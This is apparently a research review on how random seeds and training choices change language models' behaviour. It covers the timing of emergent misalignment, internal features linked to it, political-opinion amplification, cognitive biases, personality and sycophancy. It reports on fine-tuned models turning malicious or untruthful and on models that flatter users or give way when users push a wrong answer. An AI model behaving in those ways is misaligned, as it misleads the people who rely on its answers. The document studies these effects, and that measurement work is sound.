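Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because the runs that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task by their safe step. The two seeds of Qwen3-235B show why a developer should test every run. With seed 100, the model was still safe at step 24 and had learned 97% of the task. With the other seed, the safe step was step 12, when the model had learned only 75%. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because of the first run's result would have stopped it 12 steps too late.

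Results differ more sharply between seeds on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish models that learn the task first and become untruthful later from models that become untruthful while still learning. Early stopping helps only with the first kind. They leave open what determines which happens, but their results suggest that chance plays a part, because two models behaved differently with different seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed truthful until step 20 with seed 100, when it had learned the whole task, but only until step 3 with seed 200, when it had learned 6%. Llama-3.1-70B stayed truthful until step 12 with seed 100, when it had learned none of the task, and until step 32 with seed 200, when it had learned 93%.

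Turner and colleagues reported that the LoRA weights change direction abruptly when misalignment appears. If this signal were reliable, researchers could use it to time the change without testing thousands of answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while training the model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. They saw a sudden turn at about step 200 in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, and the signal didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. The model seemed to recover after only 40 sound examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the sound answers were about as long as the risky ones. The timing of a change in behaviour can therefore depend on superficial features of the data, such as answer length, as well as on the seed.

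### Whether the runs share one internal change

Two runs with different rates of misalignment might have changed in the same way to different degrees, or they might have learned different things, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models seem to have done. If they learned different things, a method developed to detect or reverse the change in one run might fail on another.

Part of the pattern seems to be in place before the seed can have any effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, inside the original instruction-tuned model, how close each of 822 test prompts is to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious on closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, but Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, so the correlation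 for individual prompts must be weaker. Nadaf similarly found that in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the direction of the first training step predicted how far the model's answer to each question would later shift towards misalignment, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Chang and colleagues likewise found that the base model largely determined which prompts got past a model's refusals.

Wang and colleagues got more direct evidence by comparing the internal features of fine-tuned models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

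In an informal check of a similar analysis, a researcher fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on bad medical advice, three times each with different seeds, and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. In Llama, 145 features were on all three lists, including all ten that an earlier run had linked to misalignment. In Qwen, 158 were on all three. If an autoencoder has 100,000 features, three random lists of 200 would almost never all include the same feature, so the runs changed each model in similar ways.

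In Qwen, however, the features linked to misalignment were less stable than the other features. Nine of the ten were on at least two lists, but only five were on all three. About eight would have been on all three if they had been as stable as the others. Ten features are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the cut-off at 200 is arbitrary. The check also compared features, not the models' behaviour, so it can't show whether a run with a higher rate of misalignment had changed these features more.

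Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size rose and fell during training. To see whether the data leaves the model's broader behaviour underspecified, so that different runs can learn different things from it, they searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss also had the better alignment score. They found no strong cases, and lower loss generally went with more misalignment.

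The largest alignment gap that Zhang and colleagues found between two runs shrinks as the number of questions grows. On a set of harmful requests, it was 15.7 points out of 100 with 24 questions, 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with 320. On 24 questions from Betley and colleagues, it was 17 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gaps to the small number of questions, which is probably right, but noise from sampling answers can't be the reason. They sampled 100 answers to each question, so each run's average over 24 questions covers 2,400 answers, and sampling gives the difference between two such averages a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points.

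The runs must therefore really have differed on those questions, but the differences largely cancelled out over a longer list. Two equally well-fitted models can get very different scores on a short test even when their scores on a long one are almost the same. Many papers on emergent misalignment use only eight questions, so some of the differences they report between models may depend on which questions were chosen.

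Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule but not the seed, on one model and one dataset. A new schedule is arguably a bigger change than a new seed, so the small gaps between schedules on long tests suggest that changing the seed would also make little difference to the average on those tests. If misalignment mostly follows the training loss, two seeds with different rates of misalignment should also differ in loss, which would be easy to check in existing runs.

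Models fine-tuned on different datasets can also change internally in similar ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. The study had only one run per dataset, so it doesn't establish that runs with different seeds also change in similar ways.

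All three runs used seed 0, and Haseeb and Tahir say they haven't established whether the same heads would recur with other seeds. The shared seed could also have made the models look more alike. If it set the starting values of the LoRA matrices, all three runs began by changing the weights within the same few randomly chosen directions. Training on each dataset with a different seed would remove this possibility, and training on one dataset with several seeds would show how consistently the same heads recur.

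Not all datasets produce similar misalignment. Li and colleagues calculated the direction in each fine-tuned model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The direction for insecure code had a similarity of only 0.18 with the direction for financial advice and −0.04 with the direction for medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code direction made it more misaligned. The informal check across seeds used medical advice, so its result may not carry over to insecure code, the dataset on which Schreiber and Goldstein reached different verdicts for different seeds.

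## Political opinions across three seeds and five training paths

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers asked models questions that had little to do with their training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on political opinions and then asked about the same opinions in different words. If runs agree when the training data determines the answer, changing the seed should have little effect here.

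The questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For political party, Liu and colleagues kept 200 questions where the most common answers among Democrats and among Republicans fall on opposite sides of the scale. They had 100 of these reworded in 25 ways each, for 2,500 training examples, and held out the other 100. They then made eleven mixtures, varying the share of examples that favour the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for education and religion, with fewer questions.

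The study trained three models that had only been pretrained, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths each, all with LoRA. Every path begins with SFT, which teaches the model to reply with an option number. One path stops there, and the others continue with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. The last stage of each path uses the mixture under study, and any earlier stage uses an even mix.

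### The agreement score

Liu and colleagues count the questions on which a model gives the Democrats' most common answer, n₁, and those on which it gives the Republicans', n₂. The agreement score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a model matches the Democrats on 63 of 100 questions, the Republicans on 27 and neither on 10. Its score is 63/90, or 0.70, where 0.5 means it sides with both equally. If 60% of its training examples favoured the Democratic answer, the model's score exceeds the Democratic share of its data by 0.10. Liu and colleagues call this excess the amplification score, and for mostly Republican data they measure how far the score falls below the Democratic share instead. In their experiments, Llama after SFT alone scored 0.72 when 60% of the examples were Democratic and 0.26 when 40% were.

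They take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so there is no sampling noise.

### The spread over three seeds

Liu and colleagues repeated every stage of the political party training with two more seeds, so a difference that arose during SFT could carry over into DPO or GRPO. The seed set the order of the data, the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the sampling during GRPO, while the training examples stayed the same. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which three runs of the last stage started from one shared model and ended with accuracies of 67.2% to 69.2%. The paper notes that this test doesn't measure the variation of the full pipeline.

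The three seeds give one standard deviation for each of the eleven mixtures. Liu and colleagues combine these into a root mean square by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For example, standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 have an average of 0.030 but a root mean square of 0.037, because squaring gives the largest one more weight. The table shows the result for each model and path. The last row, a new calculation, combines the three models in the same way.

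| Model | SFT | SFT–DPO | SFT–GRPO | SFT–DPO–GRPO | SFT–GRPO–DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.076 |
| All three | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.055 |

Nearly every answer to the trained party questions matches one group or the other, so 0.01 corresponds to about one question in 100. The typical spread therefore ranges from about one to eight questions in 100.

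Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO has the lowest variation on all three models. That is true among SFT, SFT–GRPO and SFT–DPO, but on Qwen the SFT–GRPO–DPO path varies even less. On Llama, the difference between DPO (0.023) and GRPO (0.025) is negligible.

Two features of DPO may explain its low spread. It trains on fixed pairs of answers and doesn't sample new ones, so the seed controls less than it does in GRPO. It also makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues measure confidence on a scale where 0 means that all options are equally likely and 1 means certainty. With an even mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after SFT–DPO. When one option is much more likely than the others, small differences in the weights rarely change the answer.

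Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because SFT–GRPO–DPO models also have a confidence of nearly 0.8, yet they vary the most on Llama and OLMo. A model can be confidently Democratic in one run and Republican in the next. DPO on an even mixture leaves a model close to the preference it started with, so it may preserve differences that earlier stages created.

The estimates are also rough, since each standard deviation comes from only three runs. Combining eleven mixtures helps, but not as much as eleven separate experiments would, because models with the same seed share their earlier stages.

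Results from another task don't show the same advantage for DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. Across three seeds of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.59 percentage points for SFT, 0.61 for DPO and 0.57 for a variant of GRPO. In a separate set of five DPO runs at the same size, it was 2.27 points. The larger spread may reflect a different setup or how unreliable an estimate from three runs is.

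Li also found that supervised runs with different seeds were at first identical because a software bug kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the data. If different seeds produce no variation, a researcher should check the code before concluding that the recipe is stable.

### Why GRPO might vary more

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO may vary more because different seeds lead the model to sample different answers, which receive different rewards, but they did not test this. Each new seed also changed the data order and the LoRA matrices, and they repeated SFT as well, so their results can't isolate the effect of sampling.

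Putting DPO before GRPO roughly halved the spread on Qwen and OLMo. This fits the explanation, because a more confident model samples more uniform answers and so has fewer chance differences in reward to learn from. But on Llama the same change raised the spread from 0.025 to 0.036. OLMo's results after SFT–GRPO also fit poorly, since its confidence was above 0.92 for every mixture and its spread was still 0.064. The model may have been less confident earlier in training, when the sampling mattered.

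This version of GRPO has another source of chance. Each time a question comes up, a random draw decides which party's answer earns the reward. Each original question comes up 75 times, in 25 wordings over three passes. With an even mixture, the number of draws for the Democratic answer has a standard deviation of √(75 × 0.25), or about 4.3, so one run might reward the Democratic answer 42 times and another 33 times. If the draws change with the seed, as they presumably do, two GRPO runs effectively train on slightly different data, while SFT and DPO runs use the same examples every time.

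Random variation on individual questions probably doesn't fully explain the spread between seeds, though. If each of the 100 answers varied independently with a new seed and both outcomes were equally likely, the agreement score would have a standard deviation of 0.05, or less if one outcome were more likely. The standard deviation of 0.064 for GRPO on two models suggests that a new seed moved many answers in the same direction, perhaps by making the model favour certain option numbers.

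To test the sampling explanation, one could start several GRPO runs from one saved SFT model and change only the random sampling. Similar experiments on other tasks found small differences:

- *WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs from an identical starting model, which learned to locate items on a computer screen. The seed set the sampling, the order of the prompts and the choice of 8,000 prompts. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of three tests.
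- *LODESTAR* (2026) reports reinforcement learning for a question-answering system. A second run with the same seed, in which the sampled answers, the rounding and the division of work among processors could differ, changed the score by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three data seeds, the standard deviation was 0.005.

Sampling therefore doesn't always make runs diverge, but these tasks have correct answers, so the reward pushes every run towards the same behaviour. With an even mixture of political opinions, GRPO rewards both parties' answers about equally often, so it doesn't consistently correct a run that drifts towards one party.

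### Which effects exceed the spread

The data mixture has a far larger effect than the seed. As the Democratic share rose from 0% to 100%, Llama's agreement score after SFT rose from 0.00 to 0.99. Near the middle, two successive ten-point increases in that share raised the score from 0.26 to 0.51 and then to 0.72. Each step is five or six times the seed's standard deviation of 0.042. The curve flattens towards the ends. From 60% to 100% Democratic, the score rises by only about 0.07 for every ten points, so a single pair of runs might not reveal a ten-point change in the data.

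The gaps between training paths are closer in size to the spread between seeds. The next table gives the amplification scores for party in percentage points, averaged over eight mixtures (all except 0%, 50% and 100%) with one run per mixture. The figures in brackets show how much the score at a single mixture typically varies between seeds.

| Model | SFT | SFT–DPO | SFT–GRPO | SFT–DPO–GRPO | SFT–GRPO–DPO |
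|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 (4.7) | 17.9 (1.8) | 11.4 (2.8) | 0.2 (2.4) | 17.3 (2.0) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.6 (3.9) | 17.3 (2.4) | 1.9 (7.4) | 6.1 (3.3) | 17.6 (1.9) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.8 (2.6) | 16.1 (1.4) | 13.1 (7.3) | 4.0 (3.4) | 8.1 (8.7) |

An average over eight mixtures varies no more than the figure in brackets, and usually less, so that figure is a cautious estimate of the variation. The standard deviation of the gap between two paths is roughly √(a² + b²), where a and b are their bracketed figures.

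By this measure, one difference holds on all three models. SFT–DPO–GRPO amplifies less than SFT–DPO, by 17.7 points on Llama, 11.2 on Qwen and 12.1 on OLMo, and each gap is at least 2.7 times its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. The gaps between the two orders support this on Llama (17.1 points) and Qwen (11.5 points), but on OLMo the gap is only 4.1 points, with a standard deviation of up to 9.3.

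Several other gaps are smaller than the variation between seeds. SFT and SFT–DPO differ by 4.1 points on Llama, 2.7 on Qwen and 0.7 on OLMo, all less than one standard deviation, so these runs don't show which amplifies more. The same is true of SFT–GRPO and SFT–DPO–GRPO on Qwen, where their order is the reverse of that on the other two models. Starting SFT from instruction-tuned rather than pretrained versions of the models changed agreement scores by only 0.02 on average, a difference that a new seed could easily produce.

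Liu and colleagues could compare training paths more precisely by subtracting one path's score from another's within each of their three seeds, which removes any variation that both paths share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses this method for a model trained to describe its own internal activations. Over five seeds, DPO improved on SFT by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. Without such pairing, small gaps can take many runs to confirm. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.05, and confirming a gain of five points takes 16 seeds.

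Liu and colleagues did not repeat the runs behind the paper's most surprising result. They had opinionated models answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings. The average gap between students of opposite teachers was between 1.5 and 5.6 points on trained questions, depending on the student model. A new seed might well produce a gap of that size in a single pair of students, but each average covers 45 pairs, and the gap stays positive when the results are broken down by training path, topic, student model or type of question. Chance in training is therefore an unlikely explanation, though repeating the student runs would be a better check.

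### Option numbers and opinions

The seed test covers only political party, so an odd result from a single run on another topic is hard to interpret. On education, the SFT–GRPO–DPO path gave Qwen an amplification score of −5.7 points, compared with 17.6 for party and 14.3 for religion. The topic may matter, or that set of runs may have been unusual. More seeds would show which.

The test also covers only reworded versions of training questions. Runs may differ more on new questions, as the speech models did on unfamiliar recordings. On the untrained party questions, between 11% and 17% of answers matched neither party, so those scores are based on fewer answers.

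A more serious problem is that the score may not measure opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training data in most cases reversed too, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers now tended to choose Republican ones. It had apparently learned which number to give for each question, regardless of the answer attached to it. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the training data. Shen, Singh and colleagues, in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, likewise warn that multiple-choice tests of a model's values are vulnerable to small changes in the question. The spread between seeds may therefore partly reflect differences in which option numbers the models learned to give, and the runs could vary more or less if the models explained their views in their own words.

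Few developers train an assistant on thousands of partisan survey answers. Its political opinions are more likely to be a side effect of other data, and the direction of that effect is hard to predict. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on the test, but that whether the training data was political made no difference. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to like teams from particular parts of the United States changed many of their political answers, in no clear partisan direction. The paper suggests that the models may have become less coherent and begun to produce noise. Training on the same sports data with several seeds would show whether the same opinions change each time.

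## Personality and style: developers' claims and the few measurements

Political bias is one of several traits that OpenAI has publicly described as changing from run to run. In December 2023, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, and the company replied from ChatGPT's official account on X. CIO Dive quotes a post from that account which warns that runs on the same datasets can produce models "noticeably different in personality, writing style, refusal behavior", test results and political bias. Search Engine Roundtable reproduces other posts from the same exchange, the first dated 8 December. (Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, credits the statement to OpenAI's chief executive instead.)

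The statement doesn't explain the complaints very well. OpenAI also said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, and a training seed can't change a model that nobody has retrained. At most, chance in training could explain why the November model differed from its predecessor. OpenAI gave no figures. It has probably repeated more training runs than any outside researcher, but it was answering unhappy customers and had a reason to present the change as an accident.

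An OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon later made a similar claim about GPT-4o, a model whose flattering manner some users still miss. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, Roon says a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on unchanged data. Roon attributes this to random elements of training, such as reinforcement learning, which lead to different choices in "model space" on each run. No measurements accompany the claim.

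OpenAI can copy GPT-4o's saved weights exactly, so Roon's claim must be about training a new model with the same personality. A successor would normally have a new base model and new training data, and those changes alone might leave users missing the old personality. If Roon is right, even repeating GPT-4o's entire training process would not reproduce it.

James Betker, who also worked at OpenAI, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he writes that he had trained many generative models there, and that almost all models with enough weights converge to the same point if they train on the same dataset for long enough. In his view, architecture, hyperparameters and optimizer don't determine a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." He gives no measurements in this passage either.

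### Whether the two claims conflict

Betker doesn't name a stage of training, but long training on a fixed dataset describes pretraining better than it describes reinforcement learning. For pretraining there is a good theoretical reason to expect convergence. The average loss per token is

loss = H + E[KL(p_data ‖ p_model)]

where H is the uncertainty that no model can remove, and the second term is the average gap between the data's probabilities for the next token and the model's. The loss is lowest when that gap is zero. Two models that got there would give the same probabilities in every context that occurs in the data, whatever their seeds.

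Real models only come close, and a very small gap in loss leaves room for a noticeable difference in style. Suppose 5% of the replies in a dataset open with a compliment. One model learns to do this 5% of the time and another 15% of the time. The second model's extra loss is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) ≈ 0.05

per reply. Over a reply of 300 tokens, that is less than 0.0002 per token. Betker could look at the two loss curves and reasonably conclude that the models had converged, while a user could reasonably find one of them more flattering.

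Reinforcement learning, the stage that Roon mentions, has no fixed set of answers to converge on, but runs don't necessarily diverge. If training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, there is in theory a single best solution, and chance affects only how the model gets there. But developers usually stop training long before the model reaches that solution. Without the penalty, many different personalities might earn the same reward.

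So the two men could both be right about different stages and different properties. Betker's "nothing else" is still too strong for the models tested so far. Van der Wal and colleagues found highly consistent training dynamics across pretraining seeds, which supports him, but they also found a few outlier runs. In Chang and colleagues' models, refusals depended on the pretraining run even when the dataset stayed the same. Those models are small, and Betker could reply that they lacked the weights and training time his claim requires.

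### Three seeds of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured two aspects of style, the language a model reasons in and how long it reasons, across three seeds. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model with about 36 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it with LoRA for one epoch on about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek. They then gave each model 1,000 Greek questions at temperature 0.

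| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 68.7% | 76.4% |

The reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long in the three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that language and length are stable but accuracy is not. They acknowledge that the language score is at its maximum, where it can hardly vary, and consider length better evidence.

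Length isn't obviously steadier than accuracy, though. Its standard deviation across the three runs is 10.6 words (7% of the average), and accuracy's is 4.4 points (6%). But fine-tuning changed length much more than accuracy. The model's reasoning had a median length of about 1,010 words before fine-tuning, which shortened it by roughly 80 times the standard deviation between seeds. Accuracy was 77.2% before fine-tuning, and two of the three runs ended within a point of that. One run would have been enough to establish that this recipe makes the model reason briefly and in Greek, but not whether it makes the model less accurate.

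The missing answer lines are closer to the refusals that Fraser and colleagues studied. Before the Greek training, the original Qwen model had already learned to finish with a particular line when instructed, and it nearly always did. After the training, the line was missing from 41% of responses in one run and 3% in another, a gap that sampling can't explain. The missing lines probably also account for part of the accuracy gap, because without them the scorer has to search the rest of the text for an answer.

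The seed also affected something like caution. Some of the questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one recipe, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a change in which answer the model prefers, not a loss of reasoning ability. A user would find one model much less willing to commit to an answer.

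### Thirty-two biases, three seeds each

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the nearest thing to a personality test on repeated runs. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in judgement such as favouring one's own group or preferring things to stay as they are. They used LoRA to fine-tune two pretrained-only models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 12 runs.

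Most of the tests compare two versions of a question. To measure anchoring, for example, the researchers ask a model what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first mentioning 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human tendency. Thirty of the biases have 1,000 test cases each.

Some scores changed sign between seeds. OLMo trained on Tülu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for preferring the status quo. A researcher with only the third run would report that the model resists change, the opposite of what the other two runs show. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring its own group. The gaps between the positive and negative scores are too large to be sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of at most about 0.03 for a score based on 1,000 cases. Other biases hardly changed. The same T5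 models scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.11 for judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable.

The table summarises the published scores. Every column except the last is newly calculated. The size of a bias is its average over three seeds, ignoring the sign. The correlation measures how well one run's 32 scores predict another's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Average size of a bias | Average standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between two seeds | MMLU accuracy |
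|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, Tülu 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 45–46% |
| OLMo-7B, Flan | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 47% |
| T5-11B, Flan | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 51% |
| T5-11B, Tülu 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 46–48% |

The typical spread between seeds is about as large as the typical bias, while knowledge scores barely change. Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation as mild, which seems an understatement for biases that reverse, though many of the 32 do stay near zero in every run. Those near-zero biases help explain why the correlations are so far below the 0.98 that Chang and colleagues found for refusals, because a few large swings can dominate the comparison when most scores are close to zero.

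Their main conclusion is that biases come mostly from pretraining, because models with the same base had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning data. The comparison supports ranking pretraining above fine-tuning data, but the effect is small. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they didn't. Most of the distance therefore remains when models share a base, and the seed is a plausible source of much of it.

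Averaging over seeds helps only to a limited extent. Itzhak and colleagues compared their three-run averages with the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the two models. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages account for about a quarter and a third of the variance, respectively. Part of the unexplained variance arises because the developers trained all the weights and used far more of the Flan data.

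### Sycophancy

GPT-4o became notorious for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes a repeated-seed test of something close to it, on a Turkish chat model with only 151 million parameters. After the model gives a correct answer, the user insists on a wrong number, and the test counts how often the model keeps its answer. Three models trained with the same recipe but different seeds kept the correct answer in 21 to 29 of 36 trials.

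The difference looks large but is inconclusive, because 36 trials are very few. If all three models had the same 70% chance of holding firm, their highest and lowest counts would still differ by eight or more about one time in ten. Teke also reports that three seeds of an earlier recipe deflected a request 4.2%, 8.8% and 9.1% of the time. With about 118 replies per model, that is five replies versus about ten, which is also inconclusive. On a judge's helpfulness scale, three seeds scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2. This spread covers almost the whole range of 75 to 82 that Teke had seen across his last fourteen models, whatever the recipe. He now trains every recipe with three seeds.

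Larger studies of sycophancy don't repeat their runs. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 training checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict as the assistant's reply, had the user disagree, and recorded which of 240 items the model gave way on. Models with the same base but different post-training gave way on different items. They also predicted which items the finished Tülu 3 8B would give way on, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from its own DPO stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from another model with the same base removed only 19%.

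The other model differed in data, method and chance variation during training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The DPO stage also has an advantage because it belongs to the same run as the finished model. Repeating Tülu 3's post-training with a new seed would show how well a second run of the same recipe predicts the first. Judging by the refusal patterns of Chang and colleagues' models, the second run might be a good predictor.

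In one experiment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used GRPO to reward or penalise 20 randomly chosen values, such as self-expression and clinical precision, and then measured how often each model agreed with users when it shouldn't. Emphasising a value raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others, which the researchers attribute to the content of the values. Chance is harder to dismiss here, because the error bars reflect only the choice of test answers, not differences between training runs. Even if the values had no effect, separate GRPO runs would still land on both sides of the baseline. In the main experiment, 19 of 20 deliberately chosen values raised sycophancy above the baseline, which is much harder to explain by chance unless the baseline run happened to come out low.

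### Repeated measurements of one model

Personality studies often report a standard deviation, but it usually does not measure variation between training runs. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) repeated personality questionnaires 100 times with the same models. The variance in agreeableness, 1.7 for a DeepSeek model and 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, is therefore sampling noise. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the spread over ten sets of prompts. Even "multi-seed variance" does not always refer to training seeds. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the seeds randomize which wrong answers simulated peers recommend to the model.

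*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of questionnaire scores by about 15% to 33%. Steadier answers from one model don't show that a second fine-tuning run would produce a model with the same personality.

Comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of chance either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a toolkit that scores models on 40 personality traits. For each trait, itreports the largest difference between any two models in a family, then averages these differences over the traits. The average was 0.26 for three versions of ChatGPT, 0.13 for Google's Gemini models and 0.13 for Anthropic's models. ChatGPT's personality evidently changed more between releases, but each release presumably had a new training recipe as well as a new run.

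No published study appears to have repeated a training run and measured how the repeat affected answers to a standard personality questionnaire, warmth, or a character the developer set out to create. For these aspects of personality, Roon's claim still rests on developers' testimony. One reason may be that the field is young. In early 2025, Interconnects' *Character training* described such training as important in commercial work but almost absent from the academic literature.

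### An experiment that would test the claim

*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public method that researchers can repeat to give an instruction-tuned model one of 11 personas. The developer writes a description of the character, uses it to generate preference pairs, trains the model on them with DPO, and finally fine-tunes it on generated texts in which it reflects on itself. The method works with models as small as Gemma 3 4B, so a university group could probably afford to train one persona ten or more times.

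The recipe generates its own training data, so the researchers would have to decide what counts as a repeat. Keeping one dataset and changing only the seed would test the claim about unchanged data. Generating new data each time would show how reliably the written description produces the character, which may matter more to a developer. Both versions are worth running, along with a few repeats under one fixed seed to measure the effect of rounding.

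Before training, researchers should list which traits the character description covers and which it leaves open. They should score free conversation as well as questionnaires, because the models trained on political opinions easily learned option numbers.

Researchers would need more than questionnaire scores to learn whether people notice differences between runs. They could show people two conversations and ask whether the same model produced both. Half the pairs would come from one model and half from two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe. If people were right only half the time, the runs would have the same personality for practical purposes, even if their questionnaire scores consistently differed.

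Researchers could test Roon's explanation by starting from one saved model and comparing reinforcement learning runs that differ only in sampling with supervised runs that differ only in data order. Roon's explanation suggests that the reinforcement learning runs should vary more. Betker's suggests that runs should become more alike with longer training. The recipe in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) would suit a test of Betker's explanation, because its models gained most of their warmth in the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Researchers could check whether runs that differ in warmth early on are equally warm by the end.

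## How large a difference between two models from one base must be

A difference between two models from one base counts as an effect of the recipe only if it exceeds the noise floor, calculated from the spread between identical runs.

After K evaluations, a model's score varies around its recipe's average with variance

σ² = σ²(run) + σ²(sampling)/K

Two models trained separately deviate independently, so their difference has variance σ² + σ², or 2σ². If the recipes have the same average, the difference is centred on zero. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its centre only 5% of the time, so a difference between two single runs is surprising at the 5% level if it exceeds

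1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

With k runs of each recipe, the threshold for the difference between the two averages is 1.96 × √(2/k) × σ. Extra evaluations of the same runs don't increase k. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses training seeds as the units of replication and warns that 200 test questions are not 200 independent seeds. It also averages each seed's checkpoints before comparing, because they come from the same run.

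The table gives thresholds in multiples of σ.

| Runs per recipe | Threshold if σ is known | Threshold if σ comes from these runs | Real difference with a 90% chance of passing the first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | no estimate possible | 4.58 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 4.30 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.45 |

The values in the third column are higher because a few runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and the t-distribution allows for that. The last column matters when a measured difference falls below the threshold. If the true difference between two recipes is 2.77σ, the measured difference between a single pair of runs exceeds the threshold only about half the time, so a difference below the threshold doesn't show that the recipes are equivalent.

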